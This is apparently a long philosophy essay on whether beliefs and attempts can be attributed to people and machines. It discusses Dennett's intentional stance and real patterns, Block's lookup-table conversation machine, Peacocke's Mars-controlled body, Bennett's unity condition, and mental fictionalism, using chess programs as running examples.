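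Oscar, a safety engineer at the same sort of factory, fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. His data entail an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of danger, but deriving it requires a theorem that a professor at Cambridge proves only six months after the accident. Oscar has a good excuse, because he didn't believe the equation and nobody could have expected him to. An ideally rational system, however, believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If we held Oscar to that ideal, we would have to say that he knew of the danger and let the factory blow up.

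Dennett replies in *True Believers* that the predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate". He adds that she doesn't have to credit anyone with infinitely many conclusions, only with those that bear on the situation. This second point doesn't help with Oscar, because the equation was the conclusion that bore on his situation. The predictor has to revise and accept that Oscar couldn't make that inference.

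It is harder to say how far she should revise. In a passage from *Intentional Systems* that Stich quotes, Dennett imagines a list, *T*, of all the inferences a system makes from some of its beliefs to others. If the system were ideally rational, *T* would include every valid inference. No real system has such a *T*, but *T* can't be empty either, because then we could infer nothing about the system's other beliefs from any one of them. Dennett doubts that there is any good reason to pick one set between these extremes and call it *the* set for people, or for ten-year-old girls. He compares this to adding a rule to chess that a game with no more than *k* illegal moves is still legal.

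The comparison is not very convincing, because the rules of chess decide what counts as a legal move, whereas a theory about the lemonade seller has to predict what change he will give. Someone could test him and find out which sums he gets wrong. Psychologists had been testing adults in this way for years, using deceptively hard reasoning problems, and Stich points out that their results would make no sense if we could only describe people as ideally rational. Stich (1985) later criticised philosophers' arguments that no experiment could show people to be irrational. By 1981 Dennett accepted that everyone predicts other people partly from experience of their weaknesses, but he insisted that this knowledge is added to a framework that assumes rationality.

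Stich observes that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true, so it also does not help to say that evolution has made us rational. If an animal falls ill after eating one kind of berry and then avoids everything that looks like it, most of its beliefs about what is poisonous may be false. But it will probably live longer than an animal that needs more evidence.

So we can revise Dennett's assumption and keep his method, but the revised method may not determine what a system is trying to do. Suppose a program often misses the chance to take the queen with a bishop from the far side of the board. One observer says that it wants the queen and is trying to win it, but is bad at seeing long diagonals. Another says that it sees the diagonal but isn't trying to win the queen, because it cares more about keeping its bishop at home. They can test this by setting up a position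 in which the bishop could give checkmate along the same diagonal. If the program misses that too, the first observer is probably right.

But such tests may not resolve every case. Dennett allows that two interpretations of the same person might work about equally well, and better than any other. He thinks there is then no fact about which is correct. He denies that this makes belief subjective, because it is an objective fact that the two interpretations work equally well. Still, there might be no fact about whether a system was trying to win the queen, whereas a strong realist would say that one of the interpretations must be correct.

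Stich prefers to drop the ideal of rationality altogether. On his view, saying that Anna believes it is raining means that she is in an inner state similar to the one that would lead *us* to say sincerely "it is raining". We compare her with ourselves, so the boy's poor arithmetic causes no difficulty but Otto's excuse does. This comparison is less useful for machines. A chess program may regularly make a mistake that no human player would make, and an opponent who has learned to expect it can predict the program well even though she can't imagine reasoning that way.

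Stich also thinks that beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour, and that we would have no beliefs if our brains turned out not to contain such states. But the examples of the boy and the engineer don't show this. Someone could predict people from their goals and known weaknesses, without assuming ideal rationality, and still hold that successful prediction is all there is to having a belief.

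### A table of every sensible conversation

Ned Block designed an imaginary machine to show that even perfect behaviour is not enough for intelligence. In Block, *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a judge types messages to the machine for an hour. Its programmers have already listed every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might base them on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at a teletype.

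Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the tape. Block argues that some ways of producing sensible behaviour don't involve thinking, so to know whether behaviour is intelligent, we need to know something about how it came about. He allows that a programmed machine could have intelligence of its own, since programmers might one day build one that learns and solves problems. He also allows that something could think without working as we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films, but whose psychology is very different from ours, and thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

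The table would have to hold far more replies than there are atoms in the observable universe, which contains around 10⁸⁰. Suppose that each of the judge's messages is 50 characters long, and that the keyboard has 30 symbols, enough for the alphabet, a space and a little punctuation. That allows 30⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10⁷³, possible first messages. Most of them are gibberish, but the machine needs a sensible reply to gibberish too. If the programmers write just one reply to each message, they need about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ more replies for the judge's second message. Block's own rough estimate counts only meaningful sentences. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

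So nobody could ever build the machine. Whether this saves the view that behaviour is enough for intelligence depends on exactly what the view is. It might be only that any machine engineers manage to build will be intelligent if it can talk sensibly for an hour. A machine that can't be built is no counterexample to that. But if the view is that intelligence just *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, it also has to hold for machines that nobody could build. Similarly, the claim that a forgery is just a bad copy is false if there could be a perfect forgery, even if no forger will ever be skilled enough to paint one.

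Interpretivists usually make the stronger kind of claim. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds in Dennett and Davidson the idea that we can know a priori that our best judgements about what someone believes and desires are true. When Dennett says that predictability is "all there is" to being a true believer, he seems to be saying what belief is. Block adds that the obstacle to his machine is physical, not psychological. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head, and people in that world could still think exactly as we do.

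The table's size does affect what we can infer from behaviour. A table that large could not exist, so anyone who meets a machine that talks sensibly for an hour, whatever she types, can be confident that it isn't using one. Dennett argues similarly that because the brain is finite and compact, yet can learn new words and theories almost without limit, it must use some efficient system of representation. This is a good reason to expect a certain inner organisation wherever we find rich behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour would be enough without that organisation.

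At a conference in 1978, Dennett replied to an earlier version of Block's paper. According to Block, Dennett proposed to define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion, in which every extra step multiplies the amount of computing needed. This definition excludes the lookup table. But Block answers that it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine, which concedes his point. He also thinks the condition is ambiguous. If a method has to avoid the explosion altogether, human brains may fail, since they might only postpone it for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, a smaller table combined with some clever tricks might pass.

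The second reply is less serious than the first. Dennett could say that postponing the explosion is a matter of degree, and that brains do it far better than tables. But he would still be judging intelligence partly by inner processes.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* resists this conclusion by arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of the processes behind it. One might support this by asking the machine about the morning's news, which it can't have heard. Block replies that Robinson Crusoe hadn't heard the news either. He also extends the machine to a robot with senses. Suppose its eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. The number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them in a given time. In principle the programmers could store a response to each sequence, and the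 robot would then look out of the window before saying whether it was raining. It seems that, whatever behaviour someone demands within a fixed time, a table could produce it.

### Whose attempt it is

Block also tells a chess story that a colleague assured him was true. A man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once, playing white against one and black against the other. He appears to play well against both, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other board.

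A spectator who can see only one of the boards will predict Jones's moves well if she assumes that he wants to win and can see far ahead. When he gives up a pawn to open a line to the queen, she says that he is trying to win the queen. But the one trying to win it is the grandmaster at the other board, whose moves Jones is copying. Jones isn't trying to win this game, because if he wins it he will lose the other. The spectator has detected an attempt, but her method doesn't show her whose it is. More observation would help, since Jones won't know what to play when the other grandmaster takes a break.

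With the conversation machine, nobody is sitting at another board. If the machine changes the subject whenever the judge mentions money, the judge may say it is trying to avoid talking about money. It would be odd to say the programmers were trying to avoid the topic, because they were only working out what Aunt Bertha would say. Block thinks the machine would be no more intelligent if its tapes had arisen by cosmic accident, with no programmers. If he is right, and if trying requires thought, nobody was trying to avoid the topic.

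The case is less clear if trying requires only guided behaviour. The machine has a stored reply that leads away from money however the judge brings the conversation back to it. Frankfurt asked for a mechanism that would compensate if something pushed the behaviour off course, and a big enough table will always compensate. Chess programs use much smaller tables of this kind. Programmers have computed the result of every position with seven pieces or fewer, so a program can look up a winning move. From a winning position, it will find the mate wherever its opponent moves her king. She might reasonably say that it is trying to checkmate her, even if she knows that it is only looking up moves. She would have less reason to say that it had thought of a plan.

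### A body with its controls on Mars

In 1983 the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a body that looks human but has radio equipment where its brain should be. The equipment sends everything the body senses to a computer on Mars. For each possible history of stimulation, the computer has a stored instruction that specifies what a typical human would do next, and it sends the appropriate signals back. Apart from the radio delay, which the example ignores, the body behaves just as a person would in any situation. Peacocke thought it has no beliefs or desires, because its behaviour has the wrong kind of cause.

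The problem with the cause must be the table, not the distance. If surgeons moved a woman's brain to Mars and connected it to her body by radio, she could still cross the road because she wanted to buy bread. When an ordinary man takes an umbrella because he believes it is raining, the same belief would also lead him to bring in the washing and to say "yes" if someone asked whether it was wet outside. In the computer, those three responses come from three separate entries, and an engineer could erase the one about the washing without changing the other two. So even though the body does everything that a believer would do, no single state of the computer produces all three responses, as the man's belief would.

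Suppose the body runs for a bus, waves at the driver as the bus pulls away, and then looks round for a taxi. On Adams and Mele's account, a single intention would guide a person through all of this. The computer on Mars uses a new entry at every moment, and nothing in it that we could call an intention lasts from the first step to the search for a taxi. If trying is a process that an intention starts and guides, the body wasn't trying to catch the bus.

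In a 1980 reply to Stich, Dennett had already allowed, about a similar case, that it would upset our beliefs about moral agents to discover that some "people" were organic puppets controlled by Martians. Stich replied that the puppets' behaviour would be as predictable as ever, so if prediction were enough, the discovery shouldn't trouble us. Since it obviously would, he concluded that the concept of belief we use in judging people morally is not an instrumentalist one.

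Dennett has a good answer to this for puppets with living controllers, because they are like Jones. Someone who receives a marriage proposal from a puppet will predict its later behaviour better if she finds out what the Martians want. So the most predictive interpretation attributes the plans to the Martians rather than the puppet. But this answer doesn't work for Peacocke's body, because the computer on Mars doesn't want anything beyond what the body seems to want. Dennett could exclude the body by adding a condition on inner processes, as he did for Block's machine. Or he could accept that the body really has beliefs, as some interpretivists do. Accepting this is consistent, but anyone who thought Block's machine had no more intelligence than a toaster will probably see it as a reason to reject interpretivism.

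### What a thermostat believes

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the boiler off when the room reaches that temperature. One could predict this by saying that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and now believes that it is. If that makes the thermostat a believer, being a believer seems to require very little, and so does trying to keep a room warm.

Dennett at first credits the thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold, that the boiler is off, and that it should turn the boiler on if it wants the room warmer. He then takes most of this back, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Connected to different equipment, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. All we can say is that it believes something is too high or too low and has a way to correct it.

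Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it finds out that it is in Winnipeg in December. It orders fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, and gives us more reason to say that its states are about heat. Eventually we are willing to say that it has beliefs about the particular room it is in. Dennett thinks that there is "no magic moment" at which this becomes true, and that people differ from thermostats only in degree, though enormously.

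He also says that these improvements would make the inside of the device much more complicated, so his apparently shallow standard severely constrains what a real believer can be like inside. That is true of any device we could build, but the constraint comes from engineering. Block's imaginary robot would do everything the improved thermostat does by looking up its responses in a table.

Jonathan Bennett thought that Dennett had made his own position needlessly hard to defend by attributing beliefs to the thermostat at all. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposes what he calls the unity condition, which says that we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

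Bennett imagines an aquatic animal that waves its tentacles and then brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. This may well get it food, but a rule connecting one kind of stimulus with one kind of movement covers everything it does, so saying that it wants food and thinks it can get some adds nothing. He then imagines another animal that chases, digs, waits in ambush or steals from its neighbours, depending on the circumstances. These occasions share no particular smell, sight or movement, but on each of them there was something the animal could do to get food, and it did it. Bennett thinks we are entitled to say that this animal wants food, because we couldn't describe the pattern without the idea of getting food.

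He allows for mistakes. A frog that snaps at a piece of bark hasn't found food, but the situation looked to the frog like others in which snapping would have brought it a fly.

The thermostat fails Bennett's test, since it always responds to the same kind of change in the same way. So does the target-seeking torpedo, if all it does is turn towards whichever side is louder. Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo's behaviour purposeful because it used feedback, but on Bennett's condition feedback alone doesn't justify saying that the torpedo wants to reach the ship. Someone who accepted the condition could reasonably deny that it was trying to. A good chess program passes easily. It may win a queen by baiting a knight, by attacking two pieces at once, or by moving one piece out of another's way, in positions that may look nothing alike. We need the idea of winning the queen to say what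 these games have in common.

The condition also helps to decide what a system is trying to do. Bennett considers a monkey that gives a warning cry when a leopard is near. It might be trying to get the other monkeys to climb a tree, or trying to let them know about the leopard. If it calls only when there is a tree to climb, the first, simpler description covers the facts. But if it also calls when the others should hide or stay together, the common feature of the occasions is that a leopard is nearby and the others could use that information.

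Bennett and Dennett agree that believing is a matter of degree and that it makes no difference whether a thing is an animal or an artefact. But Dennett credits the thermostat with a belief that is barely about anything, while Bennett says that some things have no beliefs at all. Bennett points out that Dennett seems to use the condition himself when he says that finding a "much too simple mechanical explanation" counts against attributing beliefs. He would like Dennett to adopt it openly and stop talking about a "stance", which makes the attribution sound like a matter of choice. Bennett's answer to the thermostat seems better, because it explains, without mentioning consciousness or what thermostats are made of, why people resist saying that a thermostat wants anything.

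Bennett's unity condition doesn't answer Block or Peacocke, though, because it requires only richer behaviour. The conversation machine steers away from money in countless different ways that have nothing else in common, so it satisfies the condition as well as Aunt Bertha does. If a chess program wins queens in a hundred different ways, that should satisfy someone who worries that it is no better than a thermostat. But someone persuaded by Peacocke will want to know whether one lasting state of the program guides it from the pawn sacrifice to the capture, and no number of games can prove that.

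Looking inside the program could change Bennett's mind too, but for a different reason. Suppose its code made it always take the most valuable piece within reach, without looking further ahead. The pawn sacrifices would then have been accidents, and a simple rule would account for everything that had looked like a plan. Block's machine has no simpler rule to discover, so an investigator who didn't ask what Aunt Bertha would say could predict its next reply only by reading the table.

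## Beliefs as real patterns, and the fictionalist alternative

Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, but his critics disagreed about whether that made beliefs real. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replies with the example of his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. Its position is as exact as that of any centre of gravity, but it is useless. Without trying to settle whether abstract objects in general exist, Dennett argues that some are worth taking seriously because they help people describe something real. For beliefs, he thinks this is a pattern in behaviour, so he has to explain how a real pattern differs from one that people only think they see.

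### Nine hundred dots

Dennett printed six pictures, which he calls frames. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, and the same program produced them all. In each row, the program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, which gives five black bars with white gaps between them. It also added random noise in varying amounts. Frame D is almost perfect. Frames A and C have 25% noise, but the bars are still easy to see. Frame F has so much noise that nobody could tell it from a random scatter.

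Suppose someone wants to send one of these frames to a friend. She can send any frame dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, one for each black or white dot. For frame D, she could instead send the rule for the bars and list the few dots that break it, which is much shorter. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett counts a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if no one ever thinks of that description.

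Dennett doesn't calculate how much shorter, but information theory gives a rough answer. As an illustration, suppose that each dot independently has the same chance *p* of being the wrong colour, that the sender uses the best possible code, and that stating the rule costs nothing. The average cost per dot is then

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

With 1% noise, about 9 of the 900 dots are wrong. Each wrong dot takes 6.64 bits to encode, because it is unexpected, while each of the 891 correct dots takes only 0.0145 bits. The whole frame takes about 73 bits instead of 900. With 10% noise it takes about 422 bits, and with 25%, as in frames A and C, about 730. With 50% noise the pattern is lost and the frame takes the full 900 bits, because each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so knowing the rule doesn't help.

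The length of a description depends heavily on the code. A sender who lists the positions of the wrong dots needs ten bits for each one, so her list takes about 90 bits with 1% noise but about 2,250 with 25% noise. She would do better to send frame A dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, even though anyone can see the bars in it. Whether a pattern is real therefore has to depend on the best possible description, not on the first one somebody tries. The sender and receiver also can't shorten the message by agreeing that the letter "F" stands for frame F. The code has to work for any frame of 900 dots, and there are so many of these that some of their names would have to be 900 bits long.

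People may miss a pattern that is there. Expert chess players can glance at a position from a real game and recall it accurately, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Novices find both boards equally hard because they miss the pattern that experts see in the real position. Dennett still thinks a pattern must be recognisable by some possible observer, which ties it loosely to observers without making it depend on any particular one.

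A short description can also fit the data by chance. A coin may land heads ten times in a row, and "all heads" describes those tosses, but a gambler who relies on it will soon lose money. According to McAllister, Dennett therefore proposes economy of description and projectability as the two marks of a real pattern. A projectable pattern carries over to new data, which Dennett often puts in terms of betting on the next dot.

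### A chess player on a grid

Dennett then turns to an example closer to belief than dots in a picture, the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of squares, each on or off, and time moves in ticks. If exactly three of a square's eight neighbours are on, the square will be on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid, and anyone who applies it patiently can predict every future state without error.

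A "glider" is a group of five squares that changes shape and, after four ticks, reappears a little further along a diagonal. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. No square moves, so at the level of the rule nothing travels across the grid. But someone who takes the design stance, describing the grid in terms of gliders and eaters, can predict a good deal without checking every square, as long as no stray debris gets in the way.

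Mathematicians have proved that someone could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of such parts. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing one would need about 10¹³ squares, which would fill a screen about three kilometres wide if each square were a millimetre across. The computer could run any program, including one that plays chess against itself.

Someone who didn't know this could stare at the screen for years and learn nothing. But a spectator might guess that it is playing chess and work out which streams of gliders stand for which moves. When she sees that a rook can safely take a queen, she can predict that the stream for "rook takes queen" will come next. To reach the same prediction from the rule, she would have to follow a few trillion squares through a few hundred thousand ticks. Dennett describes her as predicting the behavior of a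 chess player that is making moves and "trying to achieve checkmate".

People can have good reason to talk about what a machine is trying to do even when they know exactly how it works. A spectator watching a chess computer built in the Game of Life can know the game's only rule and see every square, and she still has an excellent reason to say that the program is trying to achieve checkmate. Predicting its moves from that goal is riskier than applying the rule, because the program may play badly or debris may break the computer, but she can do it in her head.

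A more serious worry is how she translates gliders into moves. If she could choose any translation she liked, she could find a game of chess in a flickering fire by deciding after each flicker which move it stood for. Millhouse (2021) thinks it is unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism, and suggests a stricter test. A system is a good instance of a pattern if a short program could compute the interpretation. By this test the grid is playing chess, because the same few rules translate every move, but the fire isn't, because its translation would need a new rule for every flicker.

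### From Fodor to Churchland

Dennett places himself in the middle of five positions on whether beliefs are real. Jerry Fodor, who holds the most realist position, thinks the pattern people see in one another's behaviour must also exist in the brain, as something like written sentences, and would be clearer there. On his view, an orderly inner process produces people's behaviour, with slips and distractions added, much as the program behind the frames printed perfect bars and then added noise.

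Dennett replies that a pattern can look orderly without coming from an orderly process. To show this, he made another frame by scattering black dots most densely around five evenly spaced columns, which produced a blur. He then repeatedly picked three vertically aligned dots at random and gave all three whichever colour most of them already had. Fairly sharp bars gradually appeared, although no step contained a rule about bars. Dennett suspects that beliefs seem so definite partly because people have to report them in separate words, even though the process in the brain may be much messier.

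Donald Davidson is less of a realist than Fodor, since he doesn't look for sentences in the brain. He thinks attributions of belief measure something real about a person, as thermometer readings measure temperature. Two interpreters may describe the same person differently, but only in the way that Fahrenheit and Celsius readings of the same temperature differ. Dennett calls his position mild realism. He holds that beliefs are real because the pattern is real, but that two good interpreters may differ in ways that converting between scales wouldn't resolve.

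The philosopher Richard Rorty was even less of a realist, and thought the pattern existed only in the mind of the observer. Dennett compares this with astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere. The difference is that people have become rich by selling astrological patterns to others, but not by betting on them. Paul Churchland, an eliminativist, is at the far end. He expects neuroscience to find something so much better that people will stop thinking that beliefs exist. Dennett agrees that a neuroscientist could in principle predict some of what now looks like noise. But if her description were hardly shorter than a list of everything in the brain, few people would want to use it. He accepts that either Fodor or Churchland may turn out to be right, but thinks both have gone well beyond the evidence.

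By 1981 Dennett had moved away from the instrumentalism of his 1971 paper, since he held that the success of the intentional stance was an objective matter. *Real Patterns* adds that the stance works because it picks out a pattern that exists even if nobody ever looks for it. The paper also answers the realist who complained that a desire for the queen should help cause the pawn's move, which a centre of gravity can't do. Dennett imagines a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning matters more than its colour or lettering, so the best way to predict the crowd is to ask what the sign leads people to believe. Dennett thinks that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a causal power.

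If the program stops pushing the pawn whenever the queen is out of reach, and resumes when the queen is back within reach, then there is a good sense in which it pushes the pawn because it is after the queen. This won't satisfy a realist who wants an inner state that causes the program to push the pawn.

The new account doesn't answer Block's objection, because his conversation machine also displays a real pattern. The phrase "what Aunt Bertha would say" describes the machine's replies far more briefly than its table does. Dennett declined to say whether his view was a kind of instrumentalism or realism, because he thought the view was clearer than either label.

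### Two interpreters who are both right

The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones betting on the colour of the next dot. Jones bets on the bars and expects to lose fairly often. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated rule and expects to be wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his rule is so easy to use that he can place more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real.

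The two descriptions are not equally good, though. Suppose that Jones's pattern leaves 25% noise. On the same simple assumptions as before, describing a frame takes Jones 730 bits and Brown 258, without counting their rules. Brown's description of a single frame is therefore shorter overall unless his rule takes at least 472 bits more to state. Even then, his description of a long enough series will be shorter, because he has to state the rule only once. Jones has a practical reason to stick to the bars, but someone who only wanted the better account of the dots should choose Brown's.

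In Dennett's more important case, neither interpreter has this advantage. Brown and Jones now interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but they simplify her psychology in different ways. As a result, they sometimes make opposite predictions, unlike Davidson's two forecasters, who never disagree about how warm it will be tomorrow. Sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. If there is no pattern in who is right, neither can learn from his mistakes.

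Brown might predict that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones that she won't. Dennett thinks that even if she does, it doesn't follow that Brown understood her better. Brown has also been wrong about her, for instance about whether she would order steak or lobster, and dismissed the error as noise. Jones may do the same with this one. If they had examined Ella closely enough in her last moments, the evidence would have favoured Brown, but both had chosen to ignore that kind of detail to make predictions at all. However, Dennett thinks an interpreter who defends his theory with ever more contrived stories about what Ella must have been thinking is simply wrong.

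Dennett concludes that there may be no further fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs. The same should apply to what someone is trying to do. Two people who have followed a chess program for years might interpret it differently. One thinks it cares most about winning pieces, and the other thinks it cares most about attacking the king. They predict most of its moves equally well, and each is right about half the time when they disagree. When it offers a pawn in one game, the first says it is trying to win the queen, and the second says it is trying to open a line to the king. If Dennett is right, there may be no fact about which of them has described the attempt correctly. It would still be a fact that the program wasn't trying to lose a pawn for nothing, because both interpretations rule that out.

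Such ties should be rarer for programs than for people. Nobody can put Ella back in the same restaurant with the same memories and a different menu, but the two spectators can restart the program from tonight's position with the queen moved out of reach, then test it on a thousand other positions. They will still be tied only if the new results split as evenly between their interpretations as the old ones did.

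The spectators could also look at a record of the program's calculations. If nearly every line the program examined ended with the capture of the queen, most people would take this as strong evidence about tonight's pawn. Dennett would say that the spectators had moved from the intentional stance to the design stance. That is true, but the evidence is still relevant, because both interpretations summarise how the program usually plays, and the question was what it was trying to do on this occasion.

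### Pretending that there is something inside

Someone who doubts that people or machines have beliefs could still talk as if they did. Fictionalism about mental states is the view that this talk works like a useful fiction. Joyce distinguishes two versions in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide*. Revolutionary fictionalists think people make false claims about beliefs and should start treating those claims as a fiction. Hermeneutic fictionalists think people have always treated them as a fiction, perhaps without noticing.

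In *Fictionalism and the folk*, Toon tentatively defends a hermeneutic version of fictionalism based on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, she is pretending that Italy is a boot, but she is also telling her listener something true about where Crotone is. Toon thinks the same happens when Ruth says "John believes that planes can fly". Ruth pretends that John has a certain inner state, and by doing so she makes a genuine claim that he is in whatever condition makes this pretence appropriate. If he refuses to board a plane because he thinks it will never leave the ground, her claim is false.

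On this account, a spectator who says that the chess program wants the queen is pretending that there is a desire inside it, and claiming that it plays in a way that makes the pretence apt. This claim can be true even if the program contains nothing like a desire. She couldn't replace her claim with a list of moves, because there are indefinitely many ways to go after a queen, and they may have nothing in common except that it is apt to describe them this way. Similarly, nobody can say in plain terms what all angry clouds have in common. Toon thinks this is why behaviourists failed to translate talk about the mind into talk about behaviour.

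Other fictionalists read "John believes that planes can fly" as short for "according to folk psychology, John believes that planes can fly", where folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Toon objects that when Ruth says this sentence, she is talking about John, not about a theory. On the fictionalists' reading, her statement would also have been false if people had developed a different folk psychology, even though John behaved in exactly the same way.

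An obvious objection to Toon is that Ruth doesn't feel as if she is pretending. He replies that people often don't notice familiar metaphors, and that some questions about beliefs, such as whether John's belief about planes is to the left or right of his desire to visit Madrid, sound as silly as asking what species the monkey on someone's back is. Toon also borrows an example from Dennett, who imagined a headline announcing that scientists had proved most left-handed people incapable of belief. Nobody would stop saying that their left-handed friends believed things. This suggests that such talk doesn't depend on what is in people's heads, but it doesn't show that the talk is pretence. Dennett concluded instead that belief was never a matter of having a particular kind of inner state.

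Philosophers disagree about how close the two views are. Joyce says it is a mistake to count Dennett as a fictionalist, because Dennett insists that beliefs exist. Hutto (2013), in *Fictionalism about folk psychology*, counts him as one in a broad sense, because beliefs on Dennett's account are at best "mildly real", and then argues against the position. The two views differ most clearly over what sentences about mental states mean. For Dennett, "the program wants the queen" is literally true if the pattern is there. Toon thinks the literal sentence describes something inside the program, and only the claim that the speaker makes by pretending is about the pattern.

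Toon argues that this helps with Block's machine. Since literal belief requires the right inner organisation, he can agree that a machine that only looks up its answers has no beliefs, while leaving open whether people do. But this is hard to combine with a later chapter, *Fictionalism and intentionality*, where he argues that the everyday idea of an inner representation is incoherent, because representations such as maps and sentences depend on social conventions and nothing inside the head does. If so, people can't literally have inner representations, and neither can the machine. He also says there that a person has a mental state because of how she behaves, in which case the machine seems to have mental states too.

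The chapter appeared in Demeter, Parent and Toon (2022), *Mental Fictionalism*, a collection that also includes critics of the approach. Its editors don't all defend the same view. According to Toon, Tamás Demeter treats folk psychology as a way for an interpreter to express her own feelings about people's behaviour. On that account, a spectator who says the program tried to win the queen is mainly expressing a reaction, perhaps admiration. Demeter's view is further from Dennett's than Toon's is, because admiration can be fitting or unfitting, but a spectator who expresses it isn't predicting the next move.

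Toon develops his account at book length in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia*, a recent critique, objects to his claim that people can't avoid the metaphor of the mind as an inner world. People described one another as wanting and fearing things long before they had a general concept of the mind, and in many places they did so without ever developing one. If that is right, talk of an inner world may be a later addition to these descriptions rather than the source of their meaning.

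### Beliefs that exist but are not real

The Polish philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko (2024) argues in *Unreal beliefs* that beliefs exist but are not real. He explains this distinction in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, a reply to his critics, by comparing beliefs to heads of state. A ceremonial president and a near-dictator are both heads of state, and diplomats have good reasons to put them in one category, but there is little to discover about heads of state in general beyond what the term already tells us. Predators, by contrast, apparently share many features besides hunting. Posłajko counts a kind as real only if it is like predators in this respect, and he thinks the evidence so far suggests that believers are more like heads of state.

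Posłajko borrows an example from Crispin Wright. Someone who believes the sea is cold may stay on the beach, or may plunge in because he enjoys cold water or wants to demonstrate British fortitude. Almost any behaviour fits the belief, so Posłajko doubts that saying what people believe helps much in predicting what they will do. He suspects that people usually anticipate one another by processes that don't involve beliefs, and then describe the result in terms of beliefs.

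This challenges Dennett more directly than Toon does, since Dennett thinks beliefs are real because attributing them predicts so much. But the swimming example isn't a strong argument against him. As with the man under the tree, an interpreter can use the belief to predict something by combining it with a desire, such as a love of cold water.

Posłajko also thinks that ordinary speakers correctly say that people have beliefs, but mistakenly assume that those beliefs are inner causes of what people do. His critics doubt that people assume this. One of them, Kalis, cites anthropological work on cultures that don't seem to explain behaviour by inner causes. Posłajko concedes that the assumption may be peculiar to the West, and that better evidence could refute him. On his view, it could be true that the chess program wanted the queen, much as it is true that somebody is a head of state, but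 the want wouldn't have caused it to push the pawn.

### Whether pretending already requires a mind

A philosopher seems to need a mind in order to claim that minds are only a useful way of talking. Baker, who argued that computers can't act, made a similar objection to philosophers who deny that people have beliefs. In *Saving Belief* (1987), she warned of what she called cognitive suicide. If nobody believes anything, it is hard to see how these philosophers could sincerely assert their theory, or how anyone could have a reason to accept it.

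Others have turned this charge against the intentional stance. If Mike has a belief only because Ike interprets him as having it, then Ike must have something in mind when he interprets Mike. As Toon reports, Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa ask "whence comes the content of Ike's attitude?" If it comes from a third person's interpretation of Ike, someone will have to interpret her too, and so on without end.

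Dennett can stop this regress at the first step. On his account, Mike has the belief if attributing it *would* be part of the best way to predict him, whether or not Ike or anyone else does so. The same is true of Ike, so the account doesn't need a first interpreter. Similarly, a lock can be easy to pick even if no burglar ever comes near it. Dennett's 1971 definition was more exposed to the objection because it tied an intentional system to someone's actual strategies, whereas in *Real Patterns* a pattern exists even if nobody finds it.

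Part of the objection still stands. To explain what it is to have a belief, Dennett has to mention attributing beliefs, which is something believers do. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to explain belief without using any mental notion, but it doesn't show that there are no beliefs or that Dennett has contradicted himself.

Fictionalists are in more trouble than eliminativists, as Joyce explains. Patricia Churchland answered the charge that eliminativism is cognitive suicide with a parody. In it, someone argues that a person who denies the existence of a vital spirit must be dead, since only a vital spirit could keep him alive, and that nobody can reason with the dead. This begs the question, because the denier also denies that life requires a vital spirit. In the same way, an eliminativist denies that asserting a theory requires belief. But a fictionalist can't deny that make-believe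 is required, because her theory is that talk about the mind involves make-believe, or that people should treat it as make-believe. If making believe is a mental state and there are no mental states, nobody can do what she describes.

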